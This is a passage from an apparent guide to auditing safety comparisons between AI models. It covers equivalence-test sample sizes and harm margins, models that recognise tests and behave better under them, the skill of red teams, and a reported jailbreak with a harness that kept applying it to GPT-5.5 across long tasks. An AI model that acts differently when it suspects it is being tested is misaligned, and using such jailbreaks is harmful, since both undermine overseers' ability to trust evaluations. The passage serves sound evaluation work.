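n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / d²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error level, and the 1.282 from an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the models really are equal. With a failure rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this gives

n = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 8.57 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,000

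With 2,000 trials per model, the interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the measured difference, so that difference has to be less than about 0.9 points to demonstrate equivalence. With fewer than about 640 trials per model, the interval extends past the margin, so the test cannot demonstrate equivalence even if both models fail exactly 5% of the time.

Halving the margin to one point raises the requirement to about 8,000 trials. The tester also needs more trials if the models differ slightly. If their true failure rates are 5% and 6%, 2,000 trials have only about a 40% chance of showing that the gap is below two points. The trials must also be independent. With ten variants of each prompt and the modest correlation used in the earlier AdvBench example, the tester would need almost 3,900 prompts to get as much information as 2,000 independent ones provide.

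Setting the margin requires a judgement about harm that can't be made statistically. A two-point margin might be acceptable for rude answers but far too wide for working instructions for a weapon. Because a wide margin makes equivalence easier to show, the tester should set it before the test and explain the choice.

An equivalence test shows only that the measured failure rates are close. Two models with different true failure rates could pass if the tester attacked one harder or used a judge that makes more mistakes on one of them. The auditor therefore has to complete the earlier steps first.

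### Models that recognise tests at different rates

A comparison that passes every check so far can still mislead if one model recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose both models misbehave 10% of the time when they think a situation is real and 1% of the time when they suspect a test. If Alder suspects a test in 20% of cases, its measured rate is 8.2%. If Birch suspects one in 90% of cases, its measured rate is 1.9%. Birch looks more than four times as safe, but both would misbehave 10% of the time in real use if neither suspected a test there.

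An auditor could correct for this by comparing only the conversations in which neither model showed signs of suspicion. But if Birch suspects a test in 90% of its conversations, only about 100 of every 1,000 would remain, and those might be unusual. The network also warns that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. If a tester can read Alder's raw reasoning but only Birch's final answers, Alder will probably appear to recognise tests more often because more of its suspicions are visible.

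A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. OpenAI describes an Apollo Research test in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that a high score might block its release. The model showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples, but it still answered correctly. The auditor should therefore ask for each model's recognition rate alongside its score, measured in the same scenarios and by the same method. She should also ask for evidence of whether each model's behaviour changes when the tester removes the signs of a test. If she has neither, she should treat a small difference in misbehaviour between rivals as unexplained.

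### What an audit cannot settle

An auditor can confirm from records that red-teamers spent 40 hours on each model, but not that they were equally good at attacking both, which can decide the result. OpenAI reports that when experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in hacking, they found one jailbreak that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had provided, then built a custom harness that kept applying it throughout long tasks. A less skilled team might have found nothing in the same time and still produced logs that looked just as thorough.

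The problem is worse when a team knows one model much better than the other. Attackers who have worked on Alder for a year will know which attacks tend to work on it, while on Birch they may spend most of their time learning how it behaves. If they find fewer failures in Birch, the auditor cannot tell how much of the difference is due to their inexperience with it.

A tester can reduce the effect of familiarity by having two teams, one familiar with each model, attack both models. If the models are equally robust, and each team achieves 30 harmful goals on the model it knows and 20 on the other, each model has 50 successful attacks against it. But the effect cancels out only if the teams are equally skilled and familiarity helps both by the same amount. A new model from a small developer may have no outside team experienced with it, and the developer's own staff have an interest in the result.

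An auditor may also be unable to confirm that the tested model is the one the public will get. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* calls for giving outside testers a version very close to the released one, but concedes that this is hard to verify. Anyone can compare the files of an open-weight model, but for a closed model the auditor usually has to rely on the developer's word or on access to its internal systems, which one rival may grant and another refuse.
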